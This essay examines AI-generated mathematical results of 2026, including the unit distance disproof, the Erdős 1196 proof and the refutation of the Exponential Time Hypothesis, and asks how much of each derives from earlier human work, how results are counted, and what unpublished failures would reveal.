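The language models that solved famous open problems in 2026 had been trained on much of the world's mathematics, so almost any part of their proofs could have come from earlier work. Borrowing is easier to detect in a proof than in a Go move, because every step of a proof needs a justification and the earlier theorems it relies on have names and dates. Ideas are harder to trace than theorems, since a model can take an approach from one paper and then prove every statement from scratch.

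### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing one, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős got more by picking a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance became one. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. At distance √1,105, where 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, it has 32. Multiplying by a new prime that is one more than a multiple of four doubles the number again.

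But the primes get larger. Five of them give 128 neighbours per point at a distance of about 1,089 grid steps, so the grid needs several million points. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3) pairs.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified version of the proof and comments by nine mathematicians. Noga Alon writes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom thinks most of them had tried to prove the conjecture, since Erdős always believed it.

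The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. Erdős's grid points are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is not prime because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and the extra neighbours come from choosing one factor or the other for each prime. Larger systems, called number fields, contain further roots such as √5 and √13. A field's size is called its degree. In a field of degree 2f, a prime can split into as many as 2f factors, which form f pairs, so one prime, such as 101, can offer f choices. Raising the degree therefore produces more neighbours from the same prime.

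A number in one of these fields has f coordinates, each a point in a plane. The construction takes all the numbers whose coordinates stay within a fixed distance and keeps only one coordinate of each, which puts the points in a single plane. In the type of field the model chose, a number that has size one in one coordinate has size one in all of them, so neighbours stay exactly one unit apart.

Suppose this gives n = 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each. Because 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours, however large f is. The conjecture rules out a fixed power of n like this. The real gain in the exponent is much smaller, only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for the simplified construction, although Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 0.014114, according to Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

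Most parts of the proof have a known source. Two quantities grow with the degree of the field and could cancel the gain. One measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field, and the other how thinly its numbers are spread. The model controlled both with infinite towers of fields that Golod and Shafarevich had constructed in 1964. To find numbers of size one, it used a counting argument much like one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007, though it needed a great many such numbers and they had needed only one. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already shown how to make primes split throughout a tower, in a stronger form than the model used. Coding theorists had used such towers for decades to build codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions.

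*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof, written in 14,831 lines of Lean. It takes only two results from earlier papers as given, both from the work of Golod and Shafarevich. This count understates how much the proof drew on earlier work, because Lean records the theorems a proof needs but not the source of its approach. The count leaves out Ellenberg and Venkatesh because the proof carries out its own version of their argument and so doesn't need their theorem.

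Alon and colleagues single out one new ingredient, letting the degree of the number fields go to infinity. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited degree. He had already thought of increasing the degree, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Sawin explains why mathematicians had little reason to try an infinite sequence of fields. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix some other field and take more and more of its points, but this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried several fields would conclude that the choice makes no difference.

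Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He thinks a few would be enough for the unit distance disproof. One is to look for a counterexample, another is to generalise the grid, and a third, proposed by Sawin, is to raise the degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture of Erdős would need many more hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious link to the problem. But even a short hint can help an expert a lot. Gowers had thought a little about unit distances, and it never occurred to him that the conjecture might be false.

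The same step appears in the model's written reasoning, which notes that extreme examples may need numbers of enormous degree and then suggests that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar reports that the model quickly went through a wide range of ideas, most of them aimed at a counterexample, and worked methodically once it reached this one. He calls the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one.

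Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite the related literature. If a human author left out such work, colleagues would assume the author didn't know it. They can't assume that of a model that is "in some sense" familiar with everything it was trained on, so the missing citations are not evidence that it worked independently. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work.

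Every part of the disproof that anyone has examined therefore derives from earlier human work. The model combined these parts for this problem and worked through the details of making them fit. Tsimerman warns against treating that as trivial, since someone attempting the construction must decide how large the primes should be, how large a region to use and how much splitting to demand, and most choices fail.

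People quickly improved on the proof. The model had controlled several primes at once, which required a delicate balance, and Sawin noticed that one prime is enough. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within weeks, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

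### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The numbers from 51 to 100 are an example. Each member a of such a set contributes 1/(a log a) to a sum, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős proved in 1935 that this sum stays below the same fixed limit for every primitive set. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the sum can exceed 1 by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows.

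Jared Lichtman had spent four years proving a related conjecture, that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set. He then worked on this problem for years and consulted other specialists. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro, a publicly available OpenAI model, found a proof. According to Lichtman, everyone since 1935 had begun by translating the problem from analysis into probability. This step was so natural that they overlooked the option of staying with analysis and using the von Mangoldt function, which equals log p for any power of a prime p and zero for every other number.

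In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), including Lichtman and Terence Tao, turned the model's output into a general method. The method uses a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one state to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

In outline, a random walk starts at some number and repeatedly divides by a prime power until it reaches 1. From 12, it can divide by 2, 3 or 4, whose von Mangoldt weights are log 2, log 3 and log 2. These add up to log 12, so the walk goes to 6 with probability log 2 ÷ log 12, or about 28%, to 4 with probability about 44% and to 3 with probability about 28%. The weights of a number's divisors always add up to its logarithm, because every number has only one factorisation into primes.

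Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the starting point is chosen at random in a suitable way from a very long range, the chance of landing on a large number a is almost exactly 1/(a log a), and the conjecture follows.

All the parts of the AI-generated proof are old. The von Mangoldt function dates from the 1890s and is standard in the study of primes, and Markov chains are about as familiar in probability. Tao thinks the paper inadvertently revealed a close connection between Markov processes and the factors of whole numbers. He adds that, in retrospect, hints of this connection can be seen scattered through the literature.

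Lichtman compares the proof to a new chess opening that people had overlooked out of taste and convention. Number theorists passed over this route because they had a more attractive one, not because they had bad experiences with it, as poker players did with overbets.

The method has also been useful beyond the original problem. Alexeev and colleagues use it to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of one that specialists saw as unifying the area. It also gives a short proof of the conjecture that took Lichtman four years to prove. By Asvin G.'s test, the method looks like a new concept, because it makes a long proof short. People deserve part of the credit for it. If Tao's word "inadvertently" is right, the model used the connection without stating it, much as Melvin's design used path identity before the physicists named it.

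### The first strip without zeros

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on several hundred open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders usually can't tell whether people suggested a direction.

The most admired result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, between real parts 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part ½, which puts them on the strip's centre line. In more than a century, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge, whose width shrinks towards zero higher up the strip. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zeros have real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter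 of the strip contains no zeros.

This limits how much the number of primes below x can differ from the standard prediction. The error is now at most about x^(7/8), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. If x is 10²⁴, this bound is 10²¹, and the Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10¹².

The paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* confirms that the proof draws on techniques by Alexander Dunn and other mathematicians. Leech and colleagues, rating the proof's originality, quote the verdict "nothing much" and add a question mark. They also note that the proof contains a new sieve, which belongs to an ancient family of methods for counting numbers by discarding those with unwanted factors.

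Experts were nevertheless astonished. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the full Riemann hypothesis). Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered it complete science fiction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

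The modest description and the astonishment are compatible, because two methods can be known for years before anyone manages to combine them, and combining them may be the whole difficulty. Calegari's remark also suggests why few people would have tried. Specialists who expect a partial result to come only with the complete one have little reason to pursue it separately. The complete result followed six weeks after the partial one.

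### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For instance, y² = x³ − 2 has one, because 5² = 3³ − 2. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no such procedure exists, but they could not settle the same question for fractions. The two questions differ because some equations, such as 2x = 1, have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

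The standard plan was to find an equation, with a variable t and some extra unknowns, that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. Attaching a copy of it to every unknown in an ordinary equation would restrict those unknowns to whole numbers. Any procedure that worked for fractions would then also settle the whole-number case, which the 1970 theorem showed to be impossible. But nobody could find such an equation.

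OpenAI's model proved that no procedure exists for fractions either, without defining the whole numbers in this way. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. One concerns elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations such as y² = x³ − 2. The other concerns modularity, the kind of link between equations and highly symmetric functions that Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

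Of the October results discussed here, this one departs most clearly from the approach people had followed. But the model may still have taken its alternative from other human work. Both supporting results belong to research programmes that people have pursued for decades, and a model that has learned about those programmes can draw on them when the usual approach fails. The case is good evidence that the model did not just continue the existing approach, but much weaker evidence that its alternative has no human source. Specialists would have to go through the 62 pages to find out whether it has one.

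### Roman Sauer's trick

Mathematicians sometimes recognise their own ideas in an AI proof. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick is to replace a manifold with an object made of many sheets. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. The replacement comes from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer and Sabine Braun had used the trick in a paper on the curvature of manifolds, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work.

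Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says could not be farther apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

He was surprised partly because the model behaved like a good mathematician. He repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. A person gets these tricks from the papers they have written or studied, while a model can draw on everybody's, including tricks that only a handful of specialists use, and can try each one on problems its inventor never looked at.

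Reports like Sauer's will tend to exaggerate how much of a proof is borrowed, because people notice their own ideas and don't report steps they fail to recognise. His account shows that an essential part of each solution came from earlier human work. It leaves open whether either solution has another essential part that did not.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best candidate for such a part comes from computer science. The problem known as 3-SAT is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule mentions up to three switches, for example "switch 5 is on, or 8 is off, or 9 is off". Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

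Over several decades, researchers had found much better algorithms for 3-SAT, the best of which took about 1.31^n steps, or roughly 2^(0.39n). The improvements reduced the number in front of n, but never to zero. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers, if not thousands, used it to argue that other problems are hard too.

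OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Both algorithms also count the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time for both as 2 to the power O(n log log n ÷ √log n), where the O stands for a constant multiple. If the constant were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million switches and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰. The number in front of n falls towards zero, though extremely slowly, so no fixed c can work.

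#### How the algorithm works

If the switches split into two groups of 50 and no rule involved both groups, one could count each group's good settings separately and multiply the counts. That would take 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Hard puzzles don't split like this, because many rules connect different groups however one divides the switches.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain in plain terms how OpenAI's main algorithm gets round this:

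1. Give every rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiply the scores of all the rules and add up the products over all settings. The total is the number of good settings.
2. Add a dial, T, that changes what the rules read. Where a rule used to read switch 2, it might now read a blend of switches 2 and 3, with weights 1 − T and T. Setting T to 0 gives back the original puzzle.
3. Choose the changes so that at certain other positions of the dial the puzzle nearly splits into teams. Where links between teams remain, let a rule read only a summary of another team, such as how many of its switches are on.
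4. At each of these positions, go through every combination of summary values. For each combination the teams are independent, so count them separately and multiply. Also work out how fast the total changes as the dial turns.
5. The total is a polynomial in T, so enough values and rates of change determine it completely. Reconstruct it and read off its value at T = 0, the position where the puzzle could not be split.

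Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. If the blend from step 2 replaces switch 2 in the second rule, the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 that rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into a team with three good settings and a team with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total falls by 2 for each unit of T, so going back to T = 0 gives 5, the right answer.

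The totals at positions other than zero are useful only because they lie on the same curve as the answer. They don't count anything themselves, so a person who thinks of an algorithm as a way of searching through settings has no particular reason to compute them.

The hard part is limiting the computation. Larger teams take longer to count, and each added switch doubles the work. Smaller teams need more summaries, which multiplies the number of combinations of summary values. Using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change at each, which quickly becomes a lot of work. Dias and Lima describe the technical heart of the proof as the construction that keeps all three amounts of work well below 2^n.

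#### Which parts are old

Many of the components have clear sources. Computer scientists have used polynomial identities to count things since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1970s. Hermite interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial from its values and rates of change, is named after a nineteenth-century mathematician. The algorithm works best when each switch appears in at most three rules, and two older techniques bring other puzzles into this form. One, developed by Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves with Francis Zane, splits a puzzle into many puzzles with fewer rules. The other replaces a switch that appears in too many rules with several copies, and adds rules that keep the copies in the same setting. A sharper version of the algorithm uses error-correcting codes.

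Even the general idea of recovering a hard value from other points on a curve has precedents. Around 1990, Richard Lipton used it to compute a quantity called the permanent for a chosen matrix from its values for random matrices along a line. He wanted to show that the permanent is about as hard to compute for typical matrices as for the worst ones, whereas the new algorithm looks for points where the problem becomes easy.

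Ryan Williams, one of three complexity theorists whom OpenAI enlisted to study the proof, judged that most of its pieces have known origins but that one "seems radically novel". Of the steps Dias and Lima describe, the most likely candidate is the dial together with the construction that makes a tangled puzzle split at chosen positions, because they present this step as the preprint's own and trace most of the surrounding techniques to earlier papers. This is an inference, and the novel piece could be elsewhere in the proof.

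Williams's judgement still deserves weight because he has spent much of his career on faster algorithms for problems like this one and would probably recognise an earlier version of the idea. It isn't proof, since the model was trained on far more text than he has read. Experts can show that part of a result came from human work by finding the source, but searching and finding nothing only makes it more plausible that the part has no human source.

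Anthropic's refutation adds a second line of evidence. According to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, after writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. The paper lists 92 references, including several on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would connect with 3-SAT. The list shows how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics, but not where the model first got its ideas.

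The two companies' models reached the same bound at about the same time, which makes it less likely that either did so by luck. It also fits the view that the ingredients were already in the literature, which both models had presumably been trained on, and that the models had only recently become good enough to combine them. But two systems with similar training could also arrive separately at the same new idea, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

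#### Why people had not found it

The refutation has no practical use, which may help explain why nobody expected it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm is just an exhaustive search unless the variables and rules together number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store. Dias and Lima calculated that if the hidden constant were 3, the general bound would beat exhaustive search only beyond about 10¹²⁶ switches, whereas the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So no experiment with real puzzles could have given any sign that the hypothesis was false.

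The method also does badly on some problems that people's methods handle well. Dias and Lima proved that one form of it needs at least 2^(c × n^(1/3)) steps, for some fixed c, even on a simple chain of rules, which ordinary methods count easily. Someone who tested an early version on small or easy cases would have seen it do worse than every other method, and would have had reason to continue only if they cared solely about how it performs as problems grow without limit.

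The result also contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis only narrowly. Brunner and colleagues point to an older assumption, proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, which they prove is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this assumption, because they divide the n in the exponent by something that grows more slowly than any power of n. Most of the results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold with slightly weaker bounds. The new algorithm also doesn't help with some other famous problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, according to Computational Complexity.

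Once people knew the answer, they quickly found other proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler ones within two days of the announcement. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained, Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore and write up the argument, but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own.

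An elementary proof of 18 pages suggests that people in 1999 already had the theory needed to refute the hypothesis, but it does not show that they would have found the refutation. Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false, which Gowers would count as a very valuable hint, and they had at least two complete proofs to read. For 27 years before that, a researcher trying to refute the hypothesis would have been working against the consensus of the field, with no encouraging example small enough for a computer to handle.

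## Counting the results: rediscoveries, borrowed ideas and counterexamples

People can cite the unit distance disproof as evidence that AI only recombines human ideas, or the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as evidence that it does more. Counting many results makes it harder to choose examples that favor one side. But counting requires deciding which results are new, and mathematicians have found that surprisingly difficult.

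### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. The model had found the solutions in published papers, although the announcement sounded like it was about ten new proofs.

The list was an online database that Thomas Bloom runs. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the search in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They explain that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Erdős scattered his questions across many papers and other sources, so people can answer one without knowing that he asked it. GPT-5 also found partial progress on ten other problems and corrected a misprint in the statement of another. This was useful, but literature search is not evidence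 that the model could devise a strategy.

A proof that a model wrote itself can also turn out to be redundant. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333 that he had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

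### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the most careful count of how often this happens. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it with a second language-model component, and revises it. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed this check.

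| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The 50 answers excluded in the last step were valid proofs of the wrong statement, a mistake Lean would not have caught. In most cases Aletheia had used the wrong one of two legitimate meanings of a technical term. In others, Erdős or the website had left out a condition, which often made the problem trivial.

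Feng and colleagues at first believed nine of the solutions were new. By the time they released the study in January, they had found earlier sources for some, which left five, three of which answered only part of a problem. Quanta Magazine reports that the count has since fallen to four, with old solutions known for the other nine. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of each problem took the team longer than any other step, including checking the mathematics.

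Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five solutions they then counted as new deserved its own research paper, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them. They considered the solution to problem 1051 the most interesting because they saw no human argument that had obviously inspired it, although it used a classical approach. They thought it highly plausible that people had discovered all the apparently new solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

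Nobody can test that suggestion directly, but one of the old solutions makes it plausible. Two mathematicians had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising it was an Erdős problem. If a published answer can go unnoticed for over 40 years, unpublished ones may well exist. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

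Aletheia had looked up some of the old solutions. It had worked out others itself, and people found the earlier solutions only later. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team read Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the literature. But Aletheia could have absorbed the solution during training and reproduced it without any trace of the source, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

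The solution to problem 397 was therefore certainly already on record, but nobody can say whether Aletheia learned it from human work or found it independently. That question doesn't arise for AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, because the program had never seen a human game.

Terence Tao set up a community wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems more broadly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tabulates its entries by how much people contributed and by what the literature already contained:

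| Type of result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Little human involvement, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| Little human involvement, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| Little human involvement, comparable literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant human involvement | 116 |

So about half of the results that AI produced with little human help have a counterpart in the literature. The wiki's first category also tends to overstate novelty, because a result stays in it until someone finds an earlier source. Feng and colleagues likewise call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

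### Borrowed steps and the misconduct complaint

An AI proof can be the first solution to a problem and still take its main step from someone else's work. Such borrowing is harder to spot than a duplicate solution because the earlier paper may be about a different problem. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, helped produce new results on four Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. He stresses that all four solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. Three appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

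This kind of borrowing led to a public dispute in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described them as solutions to problems that had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". A few days later, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about two of them.

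The first concerned how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called the practice systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

The second concerned groups, the sets of objects that mathematicians use to study symmetry. Astra had proved that at least one group cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler ones, which settled a long-standing question. The proof's key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom co-authored in 2016 and 2019. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He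 criticized the company's publicity for implying that people had been stuck when they had made recent progress.

OpenAI began its reply to Howlett with "We take responsibility" and reworded its announcement. The new text, which the website Human Progress reposted, describes ten results that each resolve or make substantial progress on a long-standing problem. It no longer mentions a decade without progress. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group and would keep improving its citations.

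Whether this was misconduct depends on what the people who published the papers knew and checked. Either way, the complaints are good evidence that two of the most exciting August results drew on earlier human ideas. The other eight may also have done so without anyone noticing, since experts probably looked hardest at the most exciting results, and Miller could recognise his own argument more easily than anyone else could.

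The complaints also don't show that people were about to find these proofs. Miller's argument had been in print for ten years and Thom's later paper for seven, and specialists in both fields could have used them.

### The October release in figures

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed.

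Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

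The results included 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list by the website ProofAtlas, so they were not limited to obscure questions that experts had neglected. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) explains that language models made the ranking by judging which problem in a pair was more important. The ranking may therefore share some biases with the models that solve the problems, so a ranking based on what mathematicians write about would be a useful check.

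### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Two months before that release, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI results in mathematics generally fall into two categories. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques that human experts working on the problem either did not know or had not thought to use. The post added that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

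These categories overlap because a counterexample is a kind of result and a known technique is a way of getting one. The unit distance disproof is a counterexample found with known techniques, and the post puts it in the second category. So we can't use the number of counterexamples to work out how many results rest on known techniques.

Counting counterexamples can test the suspicion that AI does best when a long search can end in one lucky find. An AI that looks for a counterexample can try millions of candidates, and a single success settles the question. To prove a general statement, it must find an argument that covers every case. If AI succeeded mainly through long searches, we might expect counterexamples to make up an unusually large share of its results.

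Counterexamples make up no larger a share of AI results than of human results, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then recorded which had been resolved and when. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The October release has a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results (21%). But many of the AI results on famous problems came from that release, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

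The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples. If the analysis covered 60 AI results, for instance, chance could move the share by ten percentage points in either direction. But even a sample of that size would be enough to reject the idea that most AI results are counterexamples.

The comparison is weak evidence of how original the results are, because the type of result doesn't determine whether it contains a new idea or recombines old ones. The unit distance counterexample needed infinite towers of number fields, while the proof about the first strip without zeros mostly made two existing methods compatible. So djbinder's figures don't test the second half of the claim on Schneier's blog. Any count would have difficulty testing it, because almost anything in mathematics can be broken into parts small enough for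 each to qualify as a "known technique".

### What the most-discussed problems add

djbinder's other main finding bears more directly on whether the results were out of human reach. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four.

Results like these are unlikely to come from forgotten solutions. Specialists can overlook an answer to a minor Erdős question for decades, but someone would probably have noticed a published proof of a problem discussed in hundreds of papers. People had also tried to solve these problems, and at their pace since 1992, they would have needed more than three decades to resolve as many.

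This is good evidence that most of the 32 solutions were out of human reach for many years, but it doesn't establish that for any particular one. People might have been a month from finding a few of them, and some of the resolutions came from people who relied heavily on AI. Mentions are also an imperfect measure of how hard people tried. Papers may mention a conjecture often because many theorems assume it, even if few mathematicians work on proving it.

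In December 2025, Aletheia, an AI system run on 700 problems, found a few solutions that the right expert could have produced quickly. A year later, by contrast, AI had helped to resolve about a third of the problems that mathematicians write about most. It would now be wrong to generalise from the earlier study that, for example, AI solves only neglected problems.

### Failures that nobody publishes

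When OpenAI announced the ten August results, it said each had cost under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Ten successes in 20 attempts and ten in 10,000 would support very different views of the model, and the announcement is consistent with both.

A few projects report how many problems they tried. One is First Proof, a set of ten research questions from February 2026 whose authors had found the answers but withheld them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the scores after experts judged the proofs.

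| Project | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems, December 2025 | 700 | 4 (0.6%) |
| OpenAI on First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | about 5 (50%) |
| Aletheia on First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Another DeepMind agent on Erdős problems, May 2026 | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 (9%), including partial results |

These rates don't show steady progress, because the problems differ so much. The May run, for instance, included only the 353 problems that already had a statement in formal logic. *From Solvers to Research* points out that even Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers out of 700 aren't a success rate, since some of the 13 came from papers it had found and many of the 700 may not have been open.

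First Proof had by far the highest rates. I think the most likely reason is that the mathematicians who posed its ten problems had already solved them all with the mathematics of the time. A list of open problems can include some that no existing technique will solve, and those would best reveal whether a system can do more than recombine known techniques.

People's choice of problems also affects the counts. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. Bloom's database also put the problems in one place, so AI companies could use it as a benchmark. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) sampled papers that report AI-assisted work on open problems and found that many of the problems came from existing online collections. It therefore treats its sample as evidence of the kinds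 of problems people report solving with AI, not as a full count.

Even carefully maintained lists of open problems contain mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one because the literature already contained the answer. It also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, because its wording made it much easier than the real question. A solver that resolved either one would have added to the count without finding anything new.

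Publishing only successes hides the success rate, and it also hides why a system fails. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 problems, of which 100 can be solved by combining known techniques and 900 need a new idea. A system that could only recombine might solve 80 of the first group and none of the second. The laboratory would publish 80 proofs, and anyone who studied only those would find that recombination had been enough for every one. They could not tell whether the system had failed on the other problems because it lacked new ideas or because those problems were harder.

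The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model did not solve would therefore be at least as informative as the 372 it did. If later mathematicians or systems solve many of them with techniques already known in October 2026, the model failed to find available combinations. If the solutions need concepts that nobody had then, its failures would suggest the kind of limit the Schneier post describes. Researchers can make this comparison only if OpenAI publishes the full list of problems it posed.

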